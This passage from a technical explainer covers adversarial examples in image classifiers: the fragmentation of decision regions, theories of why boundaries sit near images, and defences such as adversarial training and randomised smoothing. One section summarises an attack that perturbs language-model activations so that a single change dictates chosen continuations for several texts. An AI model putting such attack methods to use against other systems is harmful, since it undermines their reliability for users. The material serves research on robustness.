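If labels were assigned to cells independently and uniformly at random, two neighbouring cells would match with probability 1/*C*, so they would differ 90% of the time with ten classes and 99.9% of the time with a thousand. Merging touching cells that have the same label, as the definition of a decision region requires, raises this to 100%.

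The baseline is higher when some classes are more common than others. If one of ten classes had half the cells and the other nine shared the rest equally, two independent cells would match with probability (1/2)² + 9 × (1/18)², or about 28%.

### Two regions can be enough

The same perturbation can reach many different targets even if the classifier has only two decision regions. Suppose each input has 100 coordinates, and the classifier returns "cat" when all are positive and "dog" otherwise. Each class then forms a single connected region.

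Now suppose we have 100 cat images. The first has the value 1 in its first coordinate and 10 in all the others, the second has 1 in its second coordinate and 10 in all the others, and so on. Subtracting 2 from the first coordinate of every image turns the first image into a dog, because its first coordinate becomes −1. The other 99 remain cats, because theirs only falls to 8. Each coordinate controls one image in this way, so we can produce any of the 2^100 combinations of cat and dog with a single change applied to every image.

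Under the toy model, this success would imply 2^100 (about 10^30) cells around each image, but there are only two regions. The attack works because each image is close to a different part of the border, and each part faces a different direction.

### Counting inequalities

A similar argument applies to ResNet-50 if we replace its class scores near each image with affine approximations. For each image, the target class must score higher than each of the other 999 classes, and each of these comparisons is a linear inequality in the pixel values of the shared change. With 100 images, this gives 99,900 inequalities in 150,528 pixel values.

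Each inequality concerns the target's lead over one rival. If the gradients of these 99,900 leads are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, we can set every lead to any value. A solution then exists for every choice of 100 targets, and this doesn't require separate cells.

Linear independence is possible for up to 150 images, which give 149,850 inequalities. Larger batches may still have solutions. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) describes a count by Thomas Cover, which implies that random inequalities can always be satisfied when they don't outnumber the variables, and half the time when there are twice as many inequalities as variables. For ResNet-50, that would mean about 300 images.

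It is probably a coincidence that 150 is close to Fort's figure of 160, because that figure depends on stopping after 200 adjustments. If the number of pixel values set the limit, doubling the width of the images would also quadruple the number of targets, but Fort found a roughly constant increase.

In practice an attacker can ignore most of the inequalities, because raising the target's score far enough puts it above all 999 rival classes at once. Megyeri, Hegedűs and Jelasity (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Model Sets*, used this in the reverse of Fort's problem, where one change to one image must make each of several networks output the label chosen for it. At each step they considered only the strongest rival to each network's target, so six networks gave at most six inequalities. One of their methods treats these as equations and takes the shortest solution. In one example, an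 alteration invisible to the human eye made six ImageNet networks give a picture of a Gila monster six different labels: bison, balloon, pole, acorn, washbasin and custard apple.

The speed of Fort's search is also hard to explain if cells are labelled independently. The scores in one cell would not help choose the next cell to try, so a search would need about 10^300 attempts. Fort's procedure needed at most 200 adjustments, which suggests that the scores changed smoothly enough to guide it.

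### Similar images and large changes

The inequality argument depends on the gradients being independent, and for similar images they may not be. Fort tested this with 64 copies of one image, each with different random noise added. When the noise was weak, the copies were nearly identical, and no shared change could make the network assign them to 64 different classes. They became as easy to attack as 64 separate images only when the noise was so strong that the network no longer assigned them to the original class. This result is also evidence against very small cells, because if the cells were that small, weak noise would have put the copies in different ones.

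The argument also sets no limit on the size of the change. Suppose each image alone needs a change of length 1, and the directions for different images are at right angles. The shortest change that works for all *n* images then has length √*n*, which is 10 for 100 images. If the directions conflict, the change has to be longer. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Physics in Biology* (2026) notes that Cover's threshold of two inequalities per variable holds in the limit of arbitrarily large solutions, and that some nonlinear systems have a lower threshold.

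A larger change also makes the affine approximation less reliable. Fort's changes were fairly large, and the search recalculated the gradients at every step, so a single approximation around each original image probably doesn't describe the whole change. The inequality argument therefore shows that a shared change doesn't need a vast number of cells, but we can't use it to count the regions ResNet-50 has around an image.

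### Confident cells in a connected class set

The estimate of 10^300 cells is compatible with the paths that Fawzi and colleagues found between images of the same class, because the toy model's cells are areas of high confidence. Several of these separate areas can lie within one decision region, as in the confidence-threshold example. Nobody has shown that the cells belong to different regions.

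A shared change can exist even when every class has one large region. For a single image, the changes that give it its target label form a copy of the set of inputs with that label, shifted according to the image's position. A change works for every image if it lies in all of these shifted copies. The attack therefore depends on how easily the copies intersect, which depends partly on their size.

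*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) measured this size. They took random flat slices through CIFAR-10 training images and searched each slice for an input that the network assigned to a chosen different class with at least 50% probability. In a 20-layer ResNet, slices with fewer than 72 of the 3,072 dimensions typically contained such an input. A flat set would need more than 3,000 dimensions to meet slices this small, so they describe the class sets as having an effective dimension above 3,000.

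When flat sets intersect, the dimensions they lack add up. If each image's target class set lacked 70 of the 3,072 dimensions, one perturbation could move up to 43 images into their target classes, even if each class had only one region. This estimate is rough because real class sets are not flat.

The measurements agree with Fort's later result for ensembles. Finding an input that an ensemble classified confidently required higher-dimensional slices, with the dimension growing roughly in proportion to the number of networks when that number was small. Each target therefore used up more dimensions, so one perturbation can set the labels of fewer images.

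The results for random labels are harder to reconcile. Networks trained on shuffled labels also needed slices of higher dimension, so they should have allowed fewer shared targets, but in the 2023 experiment they allowed more. This may be because the two experiments used different networks, a ResNet-20 and a ResNet-50. Training on shuffled labels may also leave images closer to the decision boundary, where an unrestricted search can find a small change that a random slice would miss.

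Another experiment in Fort's paper points to at least one long high-confidence region, although Fort suggests that each such region is a very small cell. Fort optimised a change so that adding any whole multiple of it, from 1 to 60, to a photograph of a bird gave the label "nematode". The label also held between these multiples and up to about 160 times the change, so a single region seems to extend along the whole line.

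In another experiment, Fort designed a single perturbation that gave a photograph five different chosen labels when added once, twice, three, four and five times. Fort also found a plane on which the inputs labelled "turtle" form the outline of a tortoise against a background of inputs labelled "daisy". The separate "turtle" patches on that plane may still join outside it, as the two arms of the horseshoe did. Because Fort searched for a plane with this pattern, it doesn't indicate how fragmented a random plane would be.

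### Evidence from language models

No later work appears to have tested the estimate of 10^300 directly. The closest follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023), applies the same kind of attack to language models, which continue a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Fort treated each possible continuation as a class and changed the activations, the lists of numbers into which the model converts its input tokens. A single change had to give each of up to eight texts its own chosen continuation.

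The longest continuation that Fort could dictate was proportional to the number of activation values the attacker controlled and inversely proportional to the number of texts. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, controlling the 2,048 activation values of one token was enough to dictate about 119 tokens for one text. By the same rule, it would be enough to dictate about 15 tokens for each of eight texts.

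The toy model can explain why the dictated length shrinks as the number of texts grows. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, dictating *t* tokens in each of *n* texts takes about *V*^(*tn*) cells, so a fixed number of cells limits the product *tn*. But the model explains why the length grows with the number of activation values only if we also assume that the number of cells increases exponentially with the number of values. Comparing the number of constraints with the number of variables gives the same growth without this assumption, and Fort also attributes the attacks to the number of dimensions the attacker controls. The result may not carry over to images, where the number of targets grew only with the logarithm of the resolution.

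A direct test would separately apply many different shared changes to one image, all of which move it to the same target class. The path-finding algorithm of Fawzi and colleagues could then try to connect the resulting images. If it connected nearly all of them, the toy model's cells would mostly be parts of the same decision region.

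## Why decision boundaries lie so close to images

A classifier can still label a photograph "aeroplane" after noise has made the aeroplane hard for a person to see, yet label it "cat" after a change too faint to notice. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) studied this by training a convolutional network on each of the 45 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10. They used gradients to find a small change that flipped each image's label, then tried 2,000 random changes with lengths of 1, 2, 5 and 10 times that of the successful attack. In the network trained on aeroplanes and cats, a small adversarial change could flip the label of most images, but random changes ten times as long usually left the label unchanged.

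### How far noise moves an image

Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat. Only the part of a step that points straight at the boundary brings the image closer to it. This part is the step's first component if we choose perpendicular axes with the first one pointing at the boundary. The squares of all *d* components add up to *r*², where *r* is the length of the step. In a random direction, each square has the same average, *r*²/*d*, so the step typically moves the image only about *r*/√*d* towards or away from the boundary.

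CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, and √3,072 is about 55. If the boundary is flat, random noise ten times as long as the margin typically covers only 18% of the distance to it, and the chance of reaching it is less than one in 50 million. Some images in the experiment did change label, so their boundaries probably bend, or their margins are shorter than the attacks that the search found. For an ImageNet network with 150,528 input values, the noise would have to be √150,528, or about 388, times as long as the margin to typically cover the distance.

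A fairly long change can also be invisible because it is spread over so many values. A change 388 grey levels long, which is longer than the change from black to white in a single value, may alter each value by only one grey level.

This calculation compares noise with an attack and would give the same result if the boundary were 100 times further away, so it does not explain why the margin is small.

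### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

Fawzi and colleagues measured how much the decision boundary curves in two small convolutional networks, LeNet and NiN, trained on CIFAR-10. They found the nearest boundary point to each of 1,000 images and computed how sharply the boundary curves there in every direction along it. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few.

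Different images shared many of these curved directions. Fawzi and colleagues collected the most curved directions around 100 training images, then checked LeNet's boundary near 1,000 other images. The boundary was much more curved along the collected directions than along random ones. Viewed as images, the most curved directions look like small patches of stripes.

Noise confined to the top 200 shared directions changed LeNet's labels much more often than equally strong noise in the remaining directions. Fawzi and colleagues also measured how much of the length of various changes lies within the 200 directions:

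| Change | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Adversarial change | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The figure for random noise matches the expected value of √(200/3,072), or about 0.25. Adversarial changes lie much more within the shared directions than random noise does, and differences between real images lie much less within them.

Besides curvature, the boundary's orientation may help explain why noise in these directions does more harm. The shortest adversarial change points straight at the boundary, and in LeNet the part of it within the 200 directions has 0.64 of its full length. Even if the boundary were flat, noise of length *r* within those directions would typically move an image 0.64*r*/√200, or about 0.045*r*, towards it. Noise of the same length in the other 2,872 directions would typically move it about 0.014*r*, so orientation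 alone would make the movement about three times larger in the 200 directions.

### Explanations based on dimension

One explanation is that any classifier with so many inputs must have boundaries close to its images. Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) argue in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* that changing about as many pixels as there are classes can be enough to move an image into any other class.

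Twenty flat cuts through the space can produce about a million cells, one for each combination of sides. Changing one pair of coordinates by any amount can reach 40 of these combinations. With 250 coordinates there are 31,125 pairs, which together reach about 1.2 million combinations, counting repeats. Different pairs often reach the same combination, and in a simulation the pairs covered about 35% of the possible combinations. Coverage rose quickly towards 100% as the number of coordinates increased further.

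If we vary only ten pixels of an image given to a ReLU network with ten classes, then within one linear region a 10 × 10 matrix maps changes in these pixels to changes in the ten class scores. This matrix is almost always invertible, so we can produce any small change in the scores. We can then move the scores step by step towards those of an image from another class, still changing only those ten pixels. Each time we cross a border between linear regions, we use the new region's matrix. Sometimes that matrix sends the path straight back, but varying an eleventh pixel gives enough freedom to get around this.

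Shamir and colleagues tested the method on an MNIST network with one hidden layer. They made the network classify an image of a 7 as every other digit by changing the same 11 of its 784 pixels each time. They found no solution with ten pixels.

The argument doesn't show that margins are small, because it limits the number of pixels changed but not the size of the change. It also allows pixel values outside the valid range. Shamir and colleagues point out that it fails for straight-line distance, because a huge number of tiny steps can add up to a long one.

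Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove a bound that covers straight-line distance and holds for any classifier. It applies to every class that contains no more than half of all possible images. For 224×224 colour images with 256 levels per value, their formulas imply that more than 99% of the images in such a class can be given a different label by changing at most 633 of the 150,528 values. They also imply that these images can be given a different label by moving the same straight-line distance as changing every value by about four grey levels.

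In the proof, two images are linked if they differ in a single value. Suppose 1% of a class lay more than 633 links from its edge. Every image within 633 links of that 1% would then belong to the class. But if the class holds at most half of all images, the set of images reached grows so quickly with each additional link that it would become larger than the class within 633 links, which is a contradiction.

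However, nearly all possible images look like static, and the bound need not hold for the tiny fraction that are photographs. One classifier in Dai and Gifford's paper adds up all of an image's values, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and checks whether the total is above half the maximum. For a 224×224 image the threshold is 75,264, and the total for random static is usually within a few hundred of it, so changing several hundred values can flip the label. A photograph with an average brightness of 0.4 has a total of about 60,200. To flip its label, we would have to change at least 15,000 values, or brighten every value by about 25 grey levels. The bound holds for this classifier, even though most photographs are far from its boundary.

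Dai and Gifford add that the bound also applies to people, since a person who labels images on a screen and gives no label to static is a classifier too. The bound therefore cannot explain why a network changes its label when a person sees no difference.

Sutton and colleagues avoid the problem of static by modelling only inputs from the data distribution. In their simplest model, each class fills a ball of radius 1 whose centre is 0.05 from a flat boundary. In two dimensions, many points would be much further from the boundary. In 150,528 dimensions, a random point in the ball typically differs from the centre by only about 0.0026 in the direction perpendicular to the boundary, so almost every point is between 0.04 and 0.06 from the boundary. High dimension therefore puts nearly all the data at about the same distance from the boundary, but that distance is small only because the model assumes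 that the centres are close to the boundary.

### Directions that the training images don't cover

The second kind of explanation concerns the training data. Natural images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow, so they lie on or near a curved surface with relatively few dimensions, called a manifold. Training penalises wrong labels on this surface but leaves the labels just off it almost unconstrained. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argue that each extra dimension off the surface gives an attacker another direction in which to alter an image.

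A linear classifier shows how a decision boundary can end up close to the training images. Suppose cats have *x* = 1, dogs have *x* = −1, and 3,000 other coordinates are zero in every training image. The classifier starts with small random weights, and gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so the weights on the 3,000 unused coordinates never change unless something else, such as weight decay, shrinks them. If the weight on *x* ends up at 1 and each unused weight is 0.1 or −0.1, every training image gets the right label. But each image is only 1/√(1 + 3,000 × 0.01), or about 0.18, from the boundary, whereas the distance would be 1 if the unused weights were zero. The smallest change that flips an image's label is almost entirely in the unused coordinates.

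Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested the idea with two concentric circles of radius 1 and 3, one for each class. The best possible boundary lies at a distance of 1 from both circles. They placed the circles in spaces with more and more dimensions, keeping all the extra coordinates at zero, and trained networks on 1,000 points per circle. The networks became steadily easier to attack as the number of dimensions increased. One objection is that real images vary at least slightly in every direction, so training constrains the network a little in all of them.

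Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, go further and argue that training pulls the boundary towards the images. They picture the images as a horizontal sheet in three-dimensional space, with both classes mixed across it. If the boundary starts well above the sheet, all the images below it get the same label, and training lowers the boundary wherever that label is wrong. Training likewise raises a boundary that starts below the sheet. The boundary soon lies close to the sheet, and training then adds shallow dimples so that it passes just below images of one class and just above images of the other. The dimples can stay shallow because the network's scores change steeply at right angles to the sheet, which also means that a small change to an image can change its label.

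This process was visible in small networks with two or three inputs. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. The model predicts this pattern, but the pattern is only weak evidence for it, because a network that starts by giving almost every image the same label has to move the boundary in among the images to learn anything.

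### Patterns that people don't notice

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks rely on faint patterns that predict the class but that people ignore. On this view, a small change to an image can replace the patterns of one class with those of another. The boundary would then be close because the network uses real information about the class, not because it has made a mistake.

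Their main evidence is a relabelling experiment, which the 2021 paper by Shamir and colleagues describes in a version with two classes, cats and guacamole. One network is trained and then used to turn every training image into an adversarial example of the other class. Each altered image is given its new, visibly wrong label, and a second network is trained on these images alone. None of its training images both looks like a cat and has the label "cat", but the second network labels many ordinary test images correctly. The adversarial changes must therefore carry information that also helps classify unaltered images.

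The dimpled manifold model provides another interpretation. Suppose the first network's boundary passes 1 unit below each cat and 1 unit above each guacamole. The attack lowers the cats by 2 units and raises the guacamoles by 2. If the second network's boundary passes 1 unit above the lowered cats and 1 unit below the raised guacamoles, it is in the same place as the first, so the second network labels ordinary images correctly.

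But the second network could also separate its training images with a flat boundary at the height of the original sheet. This boundary would be 2 units from every altered image instead of 1, and the ordinary images would lie on it. The geometric interpretation holds only if training keeps the boundary close to the altered images. The 2021 paper objects in turn that Ilyas and colleagues don't explain what makes one pattern more fragile than another.

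Recent work suggests that superposition could explain why decision boundaries lie so close to images. A network is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. For example, ResNet-18 computes 1,000 ImageNet class scores from 512 numbers. Features that share dimensions interfere, so activating one also affects others.

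Suppose a network receives one number as evidence for each of four classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. The network has only two units. The first computes cat minus ship, and the second computes dog minus truck. The cat and dog scores are the outputs of these units, and the ship and truck scores are their negatives:

| | Cat | Dog | Ship | Truck | First unit | Second unit |
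|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original evidence | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| After the attack | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The attack changes each number by 0.1 and produces a tie between cat and dog. A slightly larger change makes the label "dog", although cat still has the most evidence. Half of the effect comes from ship and truck, which are irrelevant to the choice between cat and dog. If each class had its own unit, the label would change only when dog had more evidence than cat.

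Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that interference between features in superposition could also explain the relabelling result, because the adversarial changes would contain mixtures of features that the network uses. Few features are active at once in ordinary images, so they interfere little. An attacker can activate many of them slightly, and the small effects add up. The main difficulty is showing that this happens in an ordinary image network, where nobody has a complete list of the features.

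### Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

If interference causes adversarial examples, giving every class its own dimension should remove them, even if the inputs stay the same. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), using an artificial task like the four-class example. Because the task has an exact rule, they could recompute the correct label after every attack. When the network had as many units as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer units, attacks succeeded, and their directions closely matched those calculated from the interference, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 means the same direction).

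The training inputs in this task vary in every direction, so directions missing from the training data can't explain the attacks. But a network with enough units can learn the exact rule, and then any input change that flips its label also flips the correct label. The result shows that interference can create adversarial examples, but not that it does so in image networks.

Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the class scores. An attack that changed the prediction from truck to car also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship. They used the final layer's weights to predict how each attack would change the scores of the eight classes it didn't involve. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.89 with two units in the narrow layer and 0.16 with ten.

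With two units, two numbers determine all ten scores, so a high correlation is not very surprising. These networks also classified poorly, with 59% accuracy compared with 89% for networks with ten units. The low correlation with ten units may be more informative, because attacks on those networks still succeeded even though interference explained little of the attacks' structure. Something else must bring the boundary close in those networks. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that interference is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

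Their artificial task also bears on why an attack on one network often works on another, which the 2021 paper on dimpled manifolds leaves as its main open problem. Interference should make attacks transfer only between networks that arrange their features similarly. In the task, 98% of attacks transferred when correlations in the training data forced networks into nearly the same arrangement, but only 5% transferred when the data did not constrain the arrangement.

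Gorton and Lewis varied superposition in small networks that had to pass 100 features through 20 units. When fewer features were active at once, the networks represented more of them and generally became easier to attack. The one exception was a dip in vulnerability when the features formed opposite pairs.

Superposition could not be varied directly in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, so the evidence comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rebuild the first one's internal activity from a small number of features. The autoencoder rebuilt this activity more accurately for versions of ResNet-18 that were harder to attack, which suggests that these versions have less superposition. In the last stage of the network, a strong attack with many steps activated 2.8 times as many features as ordinary images did, but a one-step attack activated only 2% more. This fits the interference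 explanation, although strange inputs might activate more features for other reasons.

The explanation based on uncovered directions instead predicts that attacks confined to the ways real images vary should be much longer than unrestricted ones. In 2021, Shamir and colleagues used an autoencoder, which compresses images and rebuilds them, to approximate the surface on which real images lie. Attacks along this surface were indeed much longer, and they made a plane look more like a bird. Attacks that avoided the surface were only slightly longer than unrestricted ones.

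A flat boundary with a random orientation would give much the same result. In typical autoencoders, the surface has a tenth to a hundredth as many dimensions as the full space. Confining an attack to those dimensions would typically make it 3 to 10 times as long, while avoiding them would lengthen it by about 5% at most. Only a larger difference would suggest that the boundary favours directions off the surface.

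Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's measurements of attack directions also need to be compared with what random directions would give. In 501 dimensions, 93% of the attacks on their circles pointed within 10 degrees of straight off the circle, but so would more than 99.9% of random directions. The evidence is better in 11 dimensions, where the figures are 97% for attacks and about 41% for random directions.

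Another of their experiments suggests that dimension is not a complete explanation, because it kept the data and the space fixed and changed only the learning method. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, correctly labelled essentially all the adversarial examples made for the networks. In the cat and dog example with 3,000 unused coordinates, changing those coordinates adds the same amount to the squared distance to every training point, so the nearest-neighbour boundary stays at *x* = 0 and the margin stays at 1.

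The attacks on the circles were designed to fool the networks, so they were an easy test for the nearest-neighbour classifier. But Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also prove that nearest-neighbour classifiers withstand any attack up to a certain size if the training points cover the surface densely enough. On MNIST, an attack designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier fooled it, but the altered digits began to look like the digits it mistook them for.

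Fawzi and colleagues' table already includes the comparison with random directions. Dimension alone does not explain why different images share their sensitive directions, or why real images differ so little along them. Both results fit the idea that networks are most sensitive in the directions where training images vary least. Those directions could still contain faint patterns that predict the class, because the component of the difference between images that lies in them is about a tenth as long as the whole difference.

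## What fragmentation implies for robustness

A classifier is robust around an image if small changes to the image don't change the label it assigns. The number of decision regions doesn't determine where their borders lie, so a classifier with few regions can be easier to fool than one with many.

### Region count and margin on a line

Suppose an image lies at 0 on a line, and four classifiers all label it cat. They return the label dog in different places:

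- One boundary: dog everywhere above 0.01.
- Ten boundaries: the label switches between cat and dog at ±0.2, ±0.4, ±0.6, ±0.8 and ±1.
- Thin strip: dog only between 0.01 and 0.011.
- Two sides: dog below −0.05 and above 0.05.

| Classifier | Decision regions | Margin | Share labelled dog within 0.1 of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One boundary | 2 | 0.01 | 45% |
| Ten boundaries | 11 | 0.2 | 0% |
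| Thin strip | 3 | 0.01 | 0.5% |
| Two sides | 3 | 0.05 | 50% |

The ten-boundary classifier has 11 regions instead of two, but its margin is 20 times as large as the one-boundary classifier's. An attacker who can move the image by up to 0.1 always succeeds against the one-boundary classifier and never against the ten-boundary one.

The margin determines whether an attacker who can choose the change will succeed. The effect of random noise depends on how much of the surrounding space has another label. Noise spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1 changes the label in 0.5% of cases with the thin strip and in 50% with the two-sided classifier, even though the latter has the larger margin.

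An attacker may also want a particular wrong label. Suppose a traffic-sign classifier labels an image "stop", and along a line from that image the label changes to "give way" at distance 0.01 and to "speed limit" at 0.5. Swapping the two wrong labels leaves the region count, the margin and the share of wrong labels the same, but the attacker can now get "speed limit" with a change of 0.01 instead of 0.5. The class across the nearest boundary needs the smallest change, and other classes may need larger changes that can pass through several regions.

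### Random noise and the shape of the boundary

In a space with many dimensions, noise can be much more likely to carry one image across a decision boundary than another image with the same margin. Suppose an image has 100 coordinates and a margin of 1, and we add random noise with standard deviation 0.5 to each coordinate. If the boundary is flat, the noise carries the image across it 2.3% of the time. If the image is at the centre of a ball-shaped region with radius 1, the noise almost always carries it outside, because the typical length of the noise is 0.5 × √100 = 5.

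Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, make the same point with curved boundaries in a plane. They add that noise is often stronger in some directions than others. A point is safer if the noise runs mostly parallel to the nearest boundary than if it runs towards it. The margin ranks points correctly for a linear classifier with two classes and equal noise in every direction, but not in general.

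They compared robustness to random noise with robustness to adversarial examples on small data sets of measurements rather than images. One network used the Ionosphere data, with 32 numerical features per example. For each test example, they drew 10,000 noisy copies, counted how often the label stayed the same, and compared the result with the distance to the nearest adversarial example they could find. The two measures ranked some examples differently, and how well they agreed depended on the noise strength. For examples already far from the boundary, extra distance made almost no difference to the effect of noise.

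The precision of a share estimated by this sampling method doesn't depend on the number of features, although Scher and Trügler consider the method suitable only for data with few. With 10,000 copies, the standard error is at most half a percentage point, whether the input has 32 values or 150,528. Rare failures are harder to measure, since one that occurs once in a million copies would show up in only about one in 100 tests of that size. It is also hard to know what realistic noise looks like for photographs.

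### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training replaces some or all of the training images with adversarial examples and keeps the correct labels. *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* (He, Li and Song, 2018) compared networks of the same design trained with and without it. For CIFAR-10, the attacks used in training could change each pixel value by up to 8 grey levels.

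They then attacked the trained networks with Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's method, which searches for the shortest change to an image that makes the network misclassify it. Adversarial training raised the average straight-line length of this change from about 46 to 212 grey levels on CIFAR-10, but by only 20% on MNIST.

These lengths may overestimate the margins, because an attack can miss the nearest boundary. Croce and colleagues checked this on a traffic-sign network for which they could calculate almost every margin exactly. For 18.5% of the images, the Carlini–Wagner attack found a change at least 10% longer than necessary.

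Adversarial training also affected accuracy. He and colleagues measured it on samples of 100 test images, with and without a quick one-step attack. The attack could change each value by 8 grey levels on CIFAR-10 and by 0.3 on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1:

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary images | 96% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, one-step attack | 17% | 55% |
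| MNIST, ordinary images | 99% | 100% |
| MNIST, one-step attack | 9% | 94% |

A stronger attack within the same limits could lower the figures for attacked images. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which had no size limit, fooled all four networks on every image.

He and colleagues also measured the distance to the boundary in random directions. Adversarial training moved the boundary further from ordinary images on CIFAR-10, but closer on MNIST, even though the shortest attacks on MNIST became longer. Adversarial training can therefore make a network more resistant to attacks but less resistant to random changes. Scher and Trügler cite a similar finding by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, who found that image networks resistant to adversarial examples don't necessarily resist naturally occurring changes.

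He et al. measured how far images are from the decision borders and which classes lie across them, but they didn't count regions, so their results don't show whether adversarial training makes the space less fragmented or only moves the borders further from the images.

### The classes around an adversarial image

To find out which classes surround an image, He and colleagues moved away from it in 1,000 random directions for CIFAR-10 and 1,568 for MNIST, all at right angles to each other or directly opposite. In each direction they stopped when the label first changed and recorded the distance and the new label.

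The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the change to an image, so the adversarial examples it produces lie just across the decision boundary. In experiments, small steps in most directions from these examples led back to the original class. Near a flat boundary, only about half of all directions would lead back. The boundary therefore probably curves around many of these examples, leaving them in narrow parts of the wrong class's region.

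Ordinary MNIST images had a wider mix of neighbouring classes. On CIFAR-10 the difference was smaller, because the directions around an ordinary image also tended to lead to a single class.

The attack explains part of this pattern. If an attacker stops changing an image as soon as it crosses a decision boundary, the altered image will still be close to the original class's region. If the attacker moves it further into the wrong region, its surroundings may look more like those of an ordinary image.

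### Voting over nearby points

If most points near an adversarial example still have the original label, a vote among them can correct the error. Xiaoyu Cao and Neil Gong proposed such a defence, called region classification. It samples points from a small cube around the input and returns the most common label.

He et al. tested voting with 100 sampled points per image. On CIFAR-10, it raised an ordinarily trained network's accuracy on the Carlini–Wagner adversarial examples from 0% to 71%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 96% to 93%.

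They then designed an attack called OptMargin, which searches for the smallest change that makes the network mislabel both the altered image and 19 copies of it shifted in different directions. This reduced the vote's accuracy to 5%, with changes that were on average only 37% larger than those of the Carlini–Wagner attack. Accuracy was also 5% when the vote was combined with adversarial training.

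The surroundings of OptMargin examples still differed from those of ordinary images. He et al. trained a second network to tell the two kinds of image apart using the boundary distances and neighbouring classes, and it was about 90% accurate on MNIST. On a small set of ImageNet images, it did little better than guessing against the one-step attack, wrongly flagging 39% of ordinary images and missing 41% of adversarial ones. Collecting the distances could take over a minute per image. Attackers who know about the detector may also find examples with more ordinary surroundings.

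### A guaranteed radius from random noise

Randomised smoothing also uses a vote over nearby points, but it gives a guarantee that holds against any attack. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every input value and returns the label the network gives most often. The guarantee covers this vote, not the label the network gives to the image without noise.

Suppose the network labels a noisy copy of an image "cat" with probability *p*, where *p* is above one half. If an attacker shifts the image, the noisy copies shift with it, and some may leave the cat region. The probability falls most when the cat region ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift, because the shift then moves the copies directly towards the other labels.

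With a flat boundary, the probability *p* determines how far away the boundary is. Let *z* be the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed value falls with probability *p*. The boundary is then σ*z* from the image, and the vote changes only if the attacker shifts the image at least that far. Any other shape of cat region with the same *p* is at least as safe, so the certified radius is:

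*R* = σ*z*

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and *p* is 0.99. Then *z* is 2.33 and the certified radius is 0.58, or about 148 grey levels in straight-line distance. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 2 grey levels moves the image about 111 grey levels, which is inside the radius, while changing every value by 8 moves it about 443, which is outside.

We can apply the same method to the classifiers on the line, with σ = 0.1:

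| Classifier | Probability of cat | Certified radius | Original margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One boundary | 0.540 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ten boundaries | 0.955 | 0.17 | 0.2 |
| Thin strip | 0.996 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

The vote removes the thin strip because the strip contains at most about 0.4% of the noisy copies, wherever the image lies, so every input on the line is labelled cat. The certified radius is only 0.27 because it is calculated from the probability of cat at the starting image alone. Voting doesn't help the one-boundary classifier, because half of the noisy copies lie on each side when the image reaches the boundary. Smoothing can therefore remove small fragments, but it can't move a long, flat boundary away from an image.

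In practice we have to estimate *p* from a limited number of noisy copies. If we test 1,000 copies and all are labelled cat, we can be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.9931, which gives a radius of 0.62 when σ is 0.25. With 100,000 copies, all labelled cat, the radius rises only to 0.95. More noise would allow a larger radius, but the network would have to recognise much noisier images.

### Searching outward through linear regions

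For a ReLU network, the margin can be calculated without random sampling, because the decision boundary is flat within each linear region. Croce and colleagues start with the linear region that contains the image and compare the image's distance to the region's border with its distance to the decision boundary given by the score formulas that hold inside the region. If the decision boundary is closer, that distance is the exact margin. If the border is closer, they can guarantee only that the margin is at least the distance to the border.

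The three-unit network from the discussion of linear regions shows both cases. Where *x* is between 0 and 2 and *y* is negative, the cat score is *x* and the dog score is 1, so the decision boundary is at *x* = 1. The point (1.2, −1) is 0.2 from this boundary and 0.8 from the nearest border of the linear region, so its margin is exactly 0.2. The point (1.9, −1) is 0.9 from the decision boundary but only 0.1 from the border at *x* = 2, so analysing this linear region alone guarantees a margin of only 0.1.

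An algorithm called GeoCert, by Matt Jordan and colleagues, continues into the neighbouring linear regions in order of distance. For (1.9, −1), it works as follows:

1. In the starting region, it finds a decision boundary 0.9 away. The margin can't be larger than this.
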